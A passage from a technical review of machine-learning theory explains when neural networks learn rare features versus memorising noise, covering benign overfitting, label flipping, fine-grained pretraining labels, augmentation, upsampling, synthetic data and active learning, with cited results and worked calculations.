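The remaining 10 per cent, such as cars with only their wheels visible, keep large error factors. There are too few of them for the network to learn the other feature, so it fits them by memorising their noise. The network ends with 100 per cent training accuracy and 90 per cent test accuracy.

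The formal model makes the leftover examples much scarcer. With K classes, the training set contains about $K^{1.2}$ single-view examples in total. For 100 classes this comes to about 251, of which roughly 1.3 per class lack the learned feature. Noise, by contrast, is plentiful. Each input has $K^2$ patches, and the squared lengths of its noise vectors add up to about K, compared with about 1 for a feature. (These estimates set all constants to 1 and are not in the paper.)

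Let μ be the fraction of single-view examples in the data. For a sufficiently large number of classes, Allen-Zhu and Li prove that, with high probability, a single network classifies every training example correctly and has a test error between

$$0.49\,\mu \quad\text{and}\quad 0.51\,\mu .$$

The network correctly classifies nearly all test examples that contain a feature it has learned, but misclassifies nearly all single-view test examples that contain only the feature it has not learned. Its error on single-view examples is therefore about 50 per cent in testing, although it is zero in training.

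The narrow range also means that networks with different random initial weights have almost the same error rate, even though they fail on different pictures, which is why combining several networks helps. In the paper's experiments on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, test accuracy varied between training runs with a standard deviation of only 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points, and all networks reached about 100 per cent training accuracy.

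### Separating signal from noise in the weights

To find out when memorisation does harm, we need to measure it separately from feature learning. Cao and colleagues introduced a way to do this in 2022, in a model where each example has one signal patch and one noise patch. The signal is a vector v in one class and −v in the other. The noise vector $\xi_i$ of example i has standard deviation σ in every direction perpendicular to v, so its length is about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$.

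Every gradient step adds only multiples of v and of the training examples' noise vectors to a neuron's weights. At any time, the weights are therefore

$$w = w^{(0)} \pm \gamma\,\frac{v}{\|v\|^2} + \sum_{i=1}^{N}\rho_i\,\frac{\xi_i}{\|\xi_i\|^2},$$

where $w^{(0)}$ are the initial weights and the sign depends on the neuron's class. This is the signal-noise decomposition. The coefficient γ measures how much of the signal the neuron has learned, and $\rho_i$ measures how strongly it has memorised example i. Because of the divisions by squared length, each coefficient is close to the change in the neuron's inner product with the corresponding patch.

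For a neuron with activation function s, the updates are

$$\Delta\gamma = \frac{\eta\|v\|^2}{Nm}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i\, s'(\langle w, \pm v\rangle), \qquad \Delta\rho_i = \frac{\eta\|\xi_i\|^2}{Nm}\, e_i\, s'(\langle w,\xi_i\rangle),$$

where $e_i$ is the error factor $1-q_y$ of example i. The second formula is for examples of the neuron's own class, and for the other class the sign is reversed. All N examples can contribute to γ, but only example i contributes to $\rho_i$. On the other hand, the noise vector may be much longer than the signal.

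With the activation function that Cao and colleagues use, a ReLU raised to a power q greater than 2, both coefficients grow by compounding. The time the signal needs to take off is proportional to $1/\|v\|^q$, and for the noise of one example it is proportional to $N/(\sigma\sqrt{d})^q$. With the signal-to-noise ratio $\mathrm{SNR} = \|v\|/(\sigma\sqrt{d})$, the noise takes longer than the signal by a factor of

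$$N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^q .$$

If this number is large, the network learns the signal first, and no $\rho_i$ rises above the order of its initial overlap with the noise. Training and test loss both become small. If the number is small, the network memorises every training example before it learns the signal. The training loss still becomes as small as desired, but the test loss stays above a positive constant. Cao and colleagues call these outcomes benign and harmful overfitting. They prove both up to logarithmic factors and leave a narrow range in between unresolved. The term "overfitting" is a little misleading for the benign case, which involves hardly any memorisation.

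### Memorisation that does no harm

*Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) extended the analysis to the ordinary ReLU. The coefficients' growth no longer compounds, so γ stays at $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ times a typical $\rho_i$ throughout training, up to a constant factor. The theorem's conditions make $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ small, so the network memorises every training example more strongly than it learns the signal. The theorem also determines when the network still classifies new examples well.

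A rough calculation gives the answer. A new example has a new noise vector, whose inner product with each memorised one is about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of that vector's squared length, with a random sign. Together, N memorised examples therefore disturb the response by about $\rho\sqrt{N/d}$, while the signal contributes about $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2\rho$. The square of the ratio between signal and disturbance is

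$$\frac{N\|v\|^4}{\sigma^4 d} .$$

This is the quantity in the theorem. Kou and colleagues also flip a fraction p of the labels at random, so even a perfect classifier has an error rate of p. They prove that the test error is at most slightly above p if the quantity is above one constant, and at least p + 0.1 if it is below another.

Take 100 training examples, σ = 1 and $d = 10^{12}$, with all constants set to 1. (The figures are not in either paper.)

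| Length of the signal | SNR | Signal learned, relative to memorisation of one example | $N\lVert v\rVert^4/(\sigma^4 d)$ | Signal divided by disturbance on a new example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 100 | 10 |

In both rows, the network fits all its training examples almost entirely by memorising their noise. It classifies new examples little better than guessing in the upper row, but nearly always correctly in the lower row. The memorised weights don't help with new examples, but they interfere very little because there are so many dimensions.

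The cubed ReLU would fail in both cases. With a signal of length 1,000, $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^3$ is $10^{-7}$. The signal would need a length of about 215,000 for this to reach 1.

Mislabelled examples show most clearly that memorisation can be harmless. In these examples, the signal favours the opposite of the given label, so the network has to fit them through their noise. Kou and colleagues prove that the error factors of any two training examples stay within a constant multiple of each other, which prevents mislabelled examples from keeping large error factors and eventually reducing γ. An example that is fitted less well has a larger error factor, so its noise coefficient grows faster and its fit catches up with the others.

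In a simulation with 20 training examples, d = 100, a signal of length 5 and σ = 1, the quantity in the theorem was 125. The training loss approached zero and the test error reached 10 per cent, equal to the fraction of flipped labels. The gap between the largest and smallest lead in the training set never exceeded 6. The theorem does not cover this case, because it requires d to be larger than the square of the number of examples.

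### Flipping labels during training

Where memorisation is harmful, a change to the training rule might reduce it. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization in the Low SNR Regime?* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies a simple change, which flips each training label with a small probability p at every step, independently of earlier steps. The paper uses the model of Cao and colleagues with a squared ReLU, for which the boundary between learning and memorising lies near $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2 = 1$.

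When the signal is weak, ordinary gradient descent provably reaches any desired training loss but has a test error of at least 24 per cent. With random flips, the training loss stays at a constant level, while the test error falls to at most $2e^{-Cd/N^2}$ for some constant $C$.

The flips limit memorisation because a confidently fitted example has a tiny error factor when its label is correct and an error factor near 1 when its label is flipped. One flip can therefore undo many ordinary steps. On average, the two effects balance when the example's lead is

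$$\log\frac{1-p}{p},$$

which is 2.2 for p = 0.1. (This formula is not in the paper.) The network then gives the correct label a probability of 90 per cent, and further training does not raise it.

According to Huang and colleagues, the signal meanwhile keeps growing exponentially at nearly its initial rate, but their own update rules suggest slower growth. An example's updates to its own noise coefficient and to the signal always have the same sign and depend on the same error factor. Once memorisation has levelled off, the updates to the noise coefficient nearly cancel over time, so the signal should receive little net update either.

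A small effect remains because each change is proportional to a coefficient's current size. A number that rises by 10 per cent and then falls by 10 per cent ends up 1 per cent lower, so the noise coefficient stays level only if the average push is slightly positive. The signal fluctuates much less because it averages over all examples, so this slightly positive push makes it grow. But the push is proportional to the learning rate, and under the theorem's limit on that rate, growth should be slower than the proof assumes by a factor of at least about Nm. The number of steps in the theorem therefore looks too small, though much longer training may still produce the stated result.

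The experiments do show a benefit from flipping. With 200 training examples and d = 2,000, ordinary gradient descent brought the training loss close to zero but did poorly on the test set. With a flipping probability of 0.1, the training loss fluctuated around 0.5 and test accuracy improved steadily over 2,000 steps. However, the learning rate was about 250 times the theorem's limit (taking the constants in that limit as 1), and a rate that large would make the small excess matter much more. The signal was also not especially weak, since $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ was 1.6.

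In further runs with 100 to 700 examples and signal-to-noise ratios from 0.03 to 0.10, label flipping gave perfect test accuracy over a wider range of these settings than ordinary training did. Huang and colleagues also trained VGG-16, a standard image network, on part of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They added noise to the fine detail of the pictures, and the more noise they added, the greater the advantage of label flipping.

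Every example in the theoretical model contains the same signal, and flipping labels helps the network learn that signal over noise, not over a more common feature. These results therefore don't show that label flipping would help a network learn about fur.

### Rare classes and noise that carries information

Several studies since late 2024 examine training when some features or classes have few examples. *Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning* (2024) comes closest to the question of hard examples. It proves that ordinary training of a two-layer network with two neurons, on inputs made of patches, cannot learn sufficiently rare features because the network memorises noise unrelated to the label instead.

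Xu and Chen (2025), in *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, allow classes of different sizes. If all classes have the same kind of unstructured noise, their condition for classifying new examples of class c well is that

$$\frac{N_c^2\,\|v\|^4}{N_{c'}\,\sigma^4 d}$$

is large for every other class c′, where $N_c$ is the number of training examples in class c. With σ = 1, $d = 10^{12}$ and signals of length 1,000, two classes of 1,000 examples each give a value of 1,000. If one class has only 10 examples, its value falls to 0.1, on the harmful side. Cutting the larger class to 10 examples as well would raise it to 10. (These values are not in the paper.) The additional examples of the large class hurt the small one because the network memorises their noise too, and this disturbs its response to new examples.

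Xu and Chen argue mainly that noise in real data differs from class to class. Handwritten 7s, for instance, vary in different ways from handwritten 1s. If a class's noise tends to lie in its own directions, memorising that noise can help the network classify new examples of that class. In simulations with five classes and strongly class-specific noise, their network reached almost the best possible accuracy even when the signal was close to zero.

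Whether this counts as memorisation depends partly on how the term is defined. In the simulation, Xu and Chen varied how class-specific the noise was by making it stronger along one direction. A direction shared by many examples of one class and absent from other classes is effectively a feature, although its sign varies from example to example. Their definition of long-tailed data also favours a positive result, because it selects new examples whose noise already produces a large response in the correct class's neurons. It would not necessarily include a Persian cat whose fur the network has never learned to detect.

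Experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 also tested the idea. Each picture was scored by how much it adds to the characteristic variation of its class, and high-scoring pictures looked untypical, such as scrawled digits. Removing these from the training set reduced test accuracy much more than removing low-scoring ones. So at least some untypical pictures contain information that helps the network classify other pictures.

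Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, used nearly the same model to study training that protects privacy. The method limits the length of each example's gradient and adds random noise to every step, so that no single example can affect the weights much. Both measures suppress memorisation. They prove that the resulting test error is considerably higher on long-tailed examples than on the data as a whole, and find the same in experiments on digits and CIFAR-10. In the label-flipping result, by contrast, less memorisation meant better test accuracy, because the noise in the data was unrelated to the label and memorising it could not help.

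In experiments on class imbalance, rare examples begin to influence the weights late in training. *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) found that networks at first assigned nearly all training examples to the larger class. Accuracy on the smaller class fell to zero early and recovered only later, with exceptions where the classes were well separated. The later rise in training accuracy could come from features or from memorisation, and which one it is cannot be told from the accuracy curves alone. *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics of Diffusion Models* (2026) studied models that generate images instead of classifying them, and found that having less data makes a class more prone to early memorisation.

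### What perfect training accuracy can hide

The calculation for rare classes also applies, roughly, to a rare feature within a class. If only h of the N training examples contain the fur of a particular breed, the network learns that feature h/N times as strongly as one that all the examples contain, while the disturbance from memorised noise stays the same. The quantity that separates harmless from harmful memorisation is therefore multiplied by $(h/N)^2$.

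In the earlier example with 100 training pictures and signals of length 1,000, a feature in every picture had a value of 100. For a feature in one picture out of ten, the value is 1, and for a feature in only one picture, it is 0.01. The same ReLU network, with a training accuracy of 100 per cent, would classify new pictures with the common feature almost perfectly and do little better than guess on new pictures with only the rarest one. (This extension is not in the papers.)

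A correctly classified close-up in the training set is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned fur. Close-ups of the same breed kept out of training would give better evidence, because they share the fur but not the accidental details. If the network gets the training close-ups right and these wrong, it has probably memorised the training close-ups. Adding more copies of the same close-ups would not help, since each copy repeats the same noise along with the fur.

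## Training with finer labels

With class labels, the network learns fur only weakly because ears appear in k times as many pictures and make its answers confident first. In their second theorem, Hong and colleagues keep the same easy pictures and change only the labels, which now name the breed. The network has one output for each of the 2k breeds, and each output has its own group of neurons. With high probability, the network reaches a point within poly(d) steps where its chance of misclassifying a new example is o(1), for both easy and hard examples.

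The improvement does not come from a larger network. Each breed gets about $d^{1+2c_0}$ neurons, $1/d$ as many as each class had before. Since each class has at most $d^{0.4}$ breeds, the whole network is smaller than the one trained on class labels. A lower initial threshold keeps the number of detectors per feature at the same order of magnitude despite the smaller number of neurons.

### One output for each breed

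Consider the neurons behind the "Persian" output. Only Persians have Persian fur, so nothing opposes the growth of the fur detectors. The ear detectors receive mixed signals, because Persians strengthen them while Siamese and all other cats weaken them. At the start, every output has probability 1/(2k), and the two kinds of detector grow per step by

$$\Delta_{\text{fur}} = \frac{\eta s^*}{2kP}\Bigl(1-\frac{1}{2k}\Bigr), \qquad \Delta_{\text{ears}} = \frac{\eta s^*}{2kP}\cdot\frac12 .$$

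Ears therefore grow about half as fast as fur. Hong and colleagues prove that the ratio stays between roughly 1/4 and 2/3 during the part of training their proof covers. The exact value of one half and the following comparison are not in the paper. Under class labels, fur detectors gained $\eta s^*/(4kP)$ per step, so breed labels only double their initial speed. Breed labels affect ear detectors more, making them k times slower.

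Breed labels also keep the error from disappearing too early. Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2025), in *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, split the loss into two parts. For a Persian, this gives

$$-\log q_{\text{Persian}} = -\log q_{\text{cat}} \;-\; \log\frac{q_{\text{Persian}}}{q_{\text{cat}}},$$

where $q_{\text{cat}}$ is the total probability of all cat breeds. With 100 breeds per class, the loss starts at 5.30, of which 0.69 comes from the first term and 4.61 from the second. Learning ears reduces the first term but not the second, since all cats have ears. The network can reduce the second only by learning fur.

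The next table continues the earlier example with P = 1,000, $s^*$ = 20, k = 100, five detectors per feature and a learning rate of 0.01. It shows how much ears and fur add to the score of the correct output. (The figures come from the update rules, not from the paper.)

| Training steps | Class labels: ears | Class labels: fur | Breed labels: ears | Breed labels: fur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,700 | 3.2 | 0.032 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
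| 1,070,000 | 9.2 | 0.092 | 2.1 | 9.3 |

As the first row shows, Hong and colleagues stop training when some output first reaches a fixed constant of at most log(3/2), or 0.41. The network then gives the correct breed a probability of only 0.7 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent at the start. Unlike the theorem on class labels, this one therefore doesn't guarantee a small training loss. It requires only that the correct output be the highest.

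By the second row, the network gives the correct breed a 99 per cent probability, and fur has overtaken ears by a wide margin. Hong and colleagues argue that further training can only strengthen the detectors, but they sketch this argument and don't prove it.

### From breeds back to classes

To answer "cat or dog?", the network takes the highest output among the cat breeds and the highest among the dog breeds, and chooses the class with the higher of the two:

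$$\hat F_+(X) = \max_c F_{+,c}(X), \qquad \hat F_-(X) = \max_c F_{-,c}(X).$$

Suppose a hard image of a Persian cat also contains one weak dog ear of strength 0.2. At the point in training where the proof ends, the cat's fur gives the "Persian" output a score of 0.27, while the dog ear gives each dog breed's output only 0.0013, so the network classifies the image as a cat.

The choice of rule matters more than it may seem. Pirovano and colleagues use another natural rule, which adds up the probabilities of all the breeds in each class. A weak dog ear slightly raises all 100 dog outputs, whereas Persian fur raises only one cat output. With three such dog ears, the summed rule would answer "dog" at the same point in training. In the theorem's range of k, a single weak dog ear would be enough. The problem disappears with longer training, because the probability of the correct breed grows exponentially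 with its score. (This comparison is not in either paper.)

The condition $k \le d^{0.4}$ excludes what Hong and colleagues call pathologically fine labels, such as a separate label for every picture. But the theorem can't show how such labels do harm, because each batch has plenty of examples of every breed, however many breeds there are. In a real dataset, splitting a class leaves fewer pictures per label.

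### Experiments on living things

Hong and colleagues tested finer labels on much deeper networks. They first trained a network on fine labels (pretraining), then continued training it on the coarse task (fine-tuning). The baseline went through both stages with coarse labels, which made it stronger than a network trained only once.

Their most thorough experiment used 500,000 photographs from iNaturalist 2021, a collection of pictures of living things labeled by biological classification. The coarse task was to sort the photographs into 11 broad groups. The networks were ResNet34 and ResNet50, standard image networks with 34 and 50 layers. The errors are averages over several runs, at least six for each ResNet34 figure. The second column was calculated by division and is not from the paper.

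| Pretraining labels | Pictures per label | ResNet34 error | ResNet50 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 (baseline) | 45,000 | 5.25% | 4.43% |
| 13 | 38,000 | 5.40% | 4.44% |
| 51 | 9,800 | 5.10% | 4.36% |
| 273 | 1,800 | 4.83% | 4.22% |
| 1,103 | 450 | 4.79% | 4.20% |
| 4,884 | 100 | 4.82% | 4.23% |
| 6,485 | 77 | 4.84% | 4.33% |

With 1,103 labels, ResNet34 made about 9 per cent fewer errors than the baseline. Hong and colleagues describe the curve as U-shaped. The rise at the right end is clearer for ResNet50 than for ResNet34, where it is about the size of the variation between runs (a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.06 points).

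The finer labels also have to be meaningful. When Hong and colleagues assigned labels at random, ResNet34's error was at least 6.10 per cent for every number of labels they tried. They also grouped similar pictures automatically using CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. Grouping the pictures within each of the 11 classes gave errors from 5.14 to 5.37 per cent. A few coarse groupings reduced the error slightly, and the finest ones increased it. Grouping the whole dataset at once, so that a group could mix several classes, gave 5.42 per cent or more. These results fit the theory, in which a label helps only if its examples share a feature that also identifies the class.

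### Experiments on ImageNet

ImageNet21k has 12.7 million training pictures and 21,843 labels at the finest level of its hierarchy. Hong and colleagues used it to train a vision transformer, which lacks the convolutional structure of the network in the theorem, to tell whether a picture shows a living thing. Pretraining on the two coarse labels gave an error of 7.90 per cent. This fell to 7.55 per cent with 38 labels, 6.97 per cent with 519 and 6.56 per cent with the finest labels. Each figure comes from a single run, so the variation between runs is unknown.

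Instead of fine-tuning the whole network, Hong and colleagues also tried linear probing, which keeps the pretrained features fixed and trains only a new final layer. The features learned from the finest labels then gave an error of 12.5 per cent, compared with 8.3 per cent for those learned from the coarse labels. This result is harder to reconcile with the theory, because in the cat-and-dog model, features learned from breed labels should be at least as useful as those learned from coarse labels, even without fine-tuning. Hong and colleagues note that probing did worse than fine-tuning, but not that it reversed the ranking.

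In another experiment, the pretrained transformer moved on to ImageNet1k, a dataset with 1,000 classes.

| Pretraining labels | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Accuracy with linear probing |
|---|---|---|
| 21,843 | 82.51% | 81.45% |
| 5,995 | 81.28% | 78.33% |
| 2,281 | 80.26% | 75.66% |
| 519 | 77.53% | 68.95% |
| 38 | 72.75% | 57.35% |

The theorem covers only pretraining labels that are finer than the final task, so the difference of almost 10 points between the finest and the coarsest labels is weaker support than its size suggests. A network pretrained with 38 labels has never had to make most of the distinctions that the 1,000 classes require. Among the levels with more than 1,000 labels, the difference after fine-tuning is 2.25 points. For comparison, Hong and colleagues report in the 2023 version that a transformer trained on ImageNet1k alone reached 77.91 per cent. Pretraining with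 519 labels did slightly worse, even though it used about ten times as many pictures.

Splitting the ImageNet1k classes into 2,000, 4,000 or 8,000 smaller groups did not reduce the error, which was 23.28 per cent at baseline and between 23.4 and 23.8 per cent after splitting. Hong and colleagues attribute this to the small number of pictures per group. This can't be the whole explanation, because the iNaturalist networks improved with only about 100 pictures per label, while ImageNet1k still had about 500 per group when split into 2,000. Random splits of each class also did about as well as splits by similarity, so the similarity groups may not have corresponded to features the network could use.

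*On the Trade-off of Intra-/Inter-class Diversity for Supervised Pre-training* (2023) offers a theory of how fine labels should be. It proves, under its assumptions, that the best ratio of classes to pictures does not depend on the size of the pretraining dataset. The best ratio tested on iNaturalist was about 1 class per 450 pictures. The same ratio would give ImageNet21k about 28,000 classes, not far from the 21,843 that worked best. This is only a rough check, since the theory does not guarantee that different datasets have the same best ratio.

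### Average gains and hard pictures

The theory's central prediction is that finer labels help mainly with hard pictures, those that lack the common feature. The gains in these experiments fit that prediction but don't test it, because they are averages over all test pictures. On iNaturalist, error fell from 5.25 to 4.79 per cent, or 46 fewer errors per 10,000 pictures. The pictures newly classified correctly could be mostly close-ups and partial views, or ordinary pictures that the baseline narrowly got wrong. In the 2023 version, Hong and colleagues suggest only that fine features "potentially" help with a small set of hard pictures.

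A direct test would compare the two networks separately on test pictures that show the common feature and on those that do not. The nearest available evidence comes from *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (2023), which measured robustness, meaning how well networks perform when test pictures differ systematically from the training pictures. Pretraining on all 1,000 ImageNet classes gave the most robust networks, and merging those classes into 17 noticeably reduced robustness. Merging the 5,089 classes of an iNaturalist dataset into very broad groups also reduced it. Even pretraining with very coarse labels was better than no pretraining. However, pictures from a different source may still show the common feature, so they are not necessarily hard in the theorem's sense.

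In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs and trained a network on the five labels. They could then recover the original ten classes by grouping similar activations in the last layer. This contradicts a strong reading of the theory, in which the network learns nothing about subclasses. It is consistent with the theorem, because with only two subclasses per class, fur would supply about a third of the score in the cat-and-dog model.

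### Other explanations

Finer labels could also help for reasons unrelated to rare features. Hong and colleagues mention, without testing it, that finer labels might produce fewer saddle points. At these points the loss is flat but not at a minimum, and gradient descent can slow down there.

Another explanation is that finer labels add weight vectors to the final layer, which has one per class. *Blessing of Class Diversity in Pre-training* (2022) proves that a network needs fewer examples for a later task if these vectors are spread well over all directions of its internal representation. The vectors for two classes can cover at most two directions, but those for thousands of classes can cover many more. By this argument, finer labels would produce an average gain even if every test picture were easy.

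Pirovano and colleagues (revised July 2026) ran the most direct later test. They divided eight classes into two groups of four and trained small networks on either the two group labels or the eight class labels. On handwritten digits, Japanese characters, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10, finer labels helped when there were few training pictures relative to the number of weights in the network, but hurt when there were more. Where they hurt, the networks trained on fine labels also fitted the coarse labels of their training pictures less well, which suggests that the harder task used up limited capacity.

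Pirovano and colleagues attribute the differences between tasks to what they call boundary redundancy, the extent to which fine labels require distinctions that the coarse task does not. Telling cats from dogs is redundant when the task is to separate animals from vehicles, but necessary when it is to separate cats and trucks from dogs and cars. In their experiment with these four classes, fine labels never helped with the first task and consistently helped with the second.

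This result fits poorly with the theory of Hong and colleagues. Animals plausibly share common features that vehicles lack, so the natural grouping resembles the cat-and-dog model. The mixed groups have no obvious common feature that could keep the network from learning the others, so the model gives less reason to expect finer labels to help there. But the networks had only 30 hidden neurons, far fewer than the theorem requires, and the researchers measured only average accuracy, so losses on easy pictures could have hidden a gain on a few hard ones.

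In larger, convolutional networks, fine labels again helped more with mixed groups. With one convolutional layer, the benefit grew with the number of weights per training picture. In AlexNet, a deeper network with far more weights per picture, this trend reversed at the highest numbers of weights per picture. Pirovano and colleagues do not settle why.

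## Changing the data or the optimiser so that rare features are learned

Breed labels are expensive, and often nobody knows what the subclasses are. Other remedies keep the class labels and change another part of the training step. In the cat-and-dog model, each step strengthens a fur detector by

$$\Delta b = \frac{\eta s^*}{2P}\cdot\frac{1}{k}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{F}} .$$

The factor 1/k is the frequency of the fur, and the last factor is the error factor of the pictures that show the fur. Some methods raise the frequency. Others change the gradient, for instance by keeping the error factor from vanishing, and a few use a second network.

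Raising the frequency doesn't help much if the extra pictures also show ears. Twice as many ordinary Persians would only raise their fur's part of a cat score of 4.6 from 0.046 to about 0.09. Close-ups without ears are far more useful because their error factor stays high until the network has learned the fur. Suppose that 10 per cent of every batch consisted of new, clean close-ups, spread evenly over 100 breeds. Fur alone would then reach a score of 4.6 after about 1,000 times as many steps as ears need, and doubling the share of close-ups would halve this time. Without any close-ups, the time was astronomically long. (These figures come from the update rules, not from the papers.)

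### Turning common features into rare ones

Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training pictures, such as mirror images. *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar, 2022) gives the example of a training set in which most cows face right. A network may learn to recognise right-facing cows and memorise the few that face left. Adding a mirror image of every picture makes the two directions equally common.

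In their model, each example has one of K features, a patch of strong noise and some weaker background. The activation function behaves like a power q of at least 3 for small inputs, so growth compounds. A feature that occurs in a fraction ρ of the n examples takes a time proportional to 1/ρ to learn, while memorising one example's noise takes a time proportional to $n/\sigma^q$, where σ is the length of the noise vector. The network therefore memorises the examples with a given feature if there are fewer of them than about

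$$n\rho = \sigma^q .$$

This is the comparison between signal and noise that Cao and colleagues made, applied to each feature separately.

In an invented example, a training set has 1,000 images of cows, 50 of them facing left, with q = 3, σ = 5 and all constants set to 1. The cut-off is 125 examples, so the network learns the feature for right-facing cows but memorises the left-facing images. Adding a mirrored copy of every image gives 1,000 cows facing each way, and the network then learns both features.

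Shen and colleagues prove that, without augmentation, the network classifies every training example correctly before it has learned any of the rare features. They also prove that, with augmentation, it learns all K features and misclassifies almost no new examples. Both results describe the network when it first fits all its training data by a clear margin. The proof does not rule out later learning, although the gradients should be small by then.

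The theorem needs a transformation that turns one feature into another and also scrambles the noise, so that each copy effectively has new noise. Mirroring turns a left-facing cow into a right-facing one, but no mirroring or rotation turns a cat's ears into Persian fur. Cropping might help for a different reason, since some crops would cut off the ears and leave a close-up of the fur. The user needs to know which changes preserve the class, but not which examples are hard.

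In experiments on CIFAR-10, Shen and colleagues found that once half of the independent photographs were available, an altered copy was almost as useful as another independent photograph. They also added a misleading cue to pictures and found that moving only the cue, by up to two pixels in each pass through the data, considerably improved test performance. Augmentation can therefore also help by making an unwanted feature harder to learn.

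### Repeating the examples that the network learns late

If no suitable transformation exists, one can repeat the hard examples, which is called upsampling, but one has to find them first. The method that Nguyen and colleagues proposed in 2024 trains a network briefly, for about 8 of 200 passes on CIFAR-10, and divides each class into two clusters according to the network's outputs. It then duplicates the examples in the cluster with the higher average loss and restarts training from scratch.

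On CIFAR-10 this duplicated about 30 per cent of the pictures and lowered ResNet18's test error from 5.07 to 4.79 per cent. Duplicating the pictures that the network misclassified early on gave 4.98 per cent, and duplicating those with high loss gave 5.27 per cent, which was worse than no duplication. The clusters were also consistent with the forgetting score, which averaged 14.7 in the slow cluster and 3.8 in the other.

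The theorem behind the method is about a slightly different intervention. It shows that making the weak feature stronger increases its share of the gradient, whereas the method makes examples more frequent. The two are related, because in a network that cubes its inner products, doubling a feature's frequency speeds up its early growth as much as making it 26 per cent stronger. But every example in the model contains the weak feature. If 10 per cent of the examples lack the strong one, duplicating them reduces the strong feature's frequency only from 90 to 82 per cent. The main benefit should come later, when these examples supply most of the remaining gradient and there are twice as many of them. (These calculations are not in the paper.)

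Doubling the loss on the selected pictures, instead of duplicating them, gave an error of 5.33 per cent. If every training step used the whole dataset and unaltered pictures, the two methods would be identical. Some of the benefit of duplication may therefore come from the random cropping and mirroring used in training, which make the two copies different.

More copies did not help. The following table shows the test errors of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. The number of versions includes the original.

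| Versions of each slow example | Synthetic images | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.57% | 4.79% |
| 3 | 4.52% | 5.01% |
| 4 | 4.45% | 5.04% |
| 5 | 4.42% | 4.98% |

With three or more exact copies, nearly all of the improvement over 5.07 per cent disappears. Repeating each picture r times multiplies a rare feature's contribution to the gradient by r, but it does the same to the contribution of each picture's own noise, so repetition can't make the network learn the feature instead of memorising the noise. The 50 left-facing cows would remain below the cut-off of 125 however often the training set repeated them.

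Another risk is that the method duplicates mislabelled pictures, which also have a high loss early in training. The 2024 paper assumes that all labels are correct.

### New noise for the same features

The synthetic images in the table come from *Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025), which uses the same clusters but replaces the exact copies with generated pictures. The method adds some random noise to a slow example, then gives it and its class name to a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise step by step. The new picture has the same layout but different details. For example, a bird keeps its pose but its neck changes colour.

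The accompanying theorem compares exact copies with synthetic images early in training. Both speed up learning of the rare feature equally, but with r exact copies the network also learns each repeated noise vector r times as fast. With synthetic images, each noise vector is new and appears only once, so the network doesn't learn it any faster. With five versions of each, the 50 left-facing cows would count as 250 examples, which is above the cut-off of 125.

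The generator's own noise may even be somewhat worse than the noise in real pictures. Let E be the average rate at which the network would learn noise from a real example, and G the rate for a synthetic one. With r versions of each slow example, synthetic images lead to less noise learning overall if

$$(r-1)\,G < (r^2-1)\,E, \qquad\text{or}\qquad G < (r+1)\,E .$$

The left side of the first inequality counts the r − 1 synthetic versions. The right side counts r copies, each contributing r times the normal rate, and subtracts the original's contribution from the total because it is the same in both datasets. With r = 5, the synthetic noise could be up to six times as bad by this measure.

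The experiment supports this explanation fairly well. Adding either five exact copies or five synthetic versions makes the training set about 2.2 times its original size, so longer training cannot explain the difference between 4.98 and 4.42 per cent error. The choice of examples also mattered. When the researchers combined diffusion with a standard set of random alterations, applying both to the slow examples alone gave an error of 3.81 per cent, while applying them to all examples gave 4.20 per cent.

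*Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?* also argues that exact copies make the gradient vary more from batch to batch, because the same picture can appear twice in one batch. But with five copies of 30 per cent of 50,000 pictures and batches of 128, its formula implies only about 0.3 per cent more variance (a calculation not in the paper).

Each synthetic image has to stay close to the original without copying it. With one synthetic version per slow example, the error was 4.94 per cent with 10 denoising steps, 4.56 per cent with 50 and 4.99 per cent with 100. Starting from pure noise instead of a real picture gave worse results than leaving the dataset unchanged. The method could also fail if the generator had not learned the rare feature. Given a close-up of Persian fur and the word "cat", it might produce the fur of a more common breed, or add ears.

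### Asking for labels where the network is unsure

Active learning is useful when unlabelled pictures are plentiful but labels are expensive. A network trained on a few labelled examples selects which unlabelled examples people should label next. *Provably Neural Active Learning Succeeds via Prioritizing Perplexing Samples* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) analyses two common selection rules. Uncertainty sampling selects the examples on which the network is least confident, and diversity sampling selects those whose internal representation is furthest from the average representation of the labelled examples.

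In the model, each example contains either a strong, common feature or, with probability p, a weak, rare one. Both rules provably select the examples whose feature the network has learned least. After retraining from scratch with the new labels, the network has a very small test error. With the same number of labels for randomly chosen examples, its error is at least 0.12 times the share of rare-feature examples in the test data. Random choice needs about 1/p times as many labels to do as well as the selective rules.

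The reason is that the condition Kou and colleagues found for harmless memorisation applies to each feature v separately, so $n_v\|v\|^4/(\sigma^4 d)$ has to be large enough for each one, where $n_v$ is the number of labelled examples that contain v. Bu and colleagues ran a simulation with d = 2,000, σ = 1, p = 0.2, a common feature of length 9 and a rare one of length 3. The network began with 10 labelled examples and then received labels for 30 more from a pool of 190. The next table gives the expected values for the rare feature, calculated here from these settings. The middle row assumes every selected example contains the rare feature.

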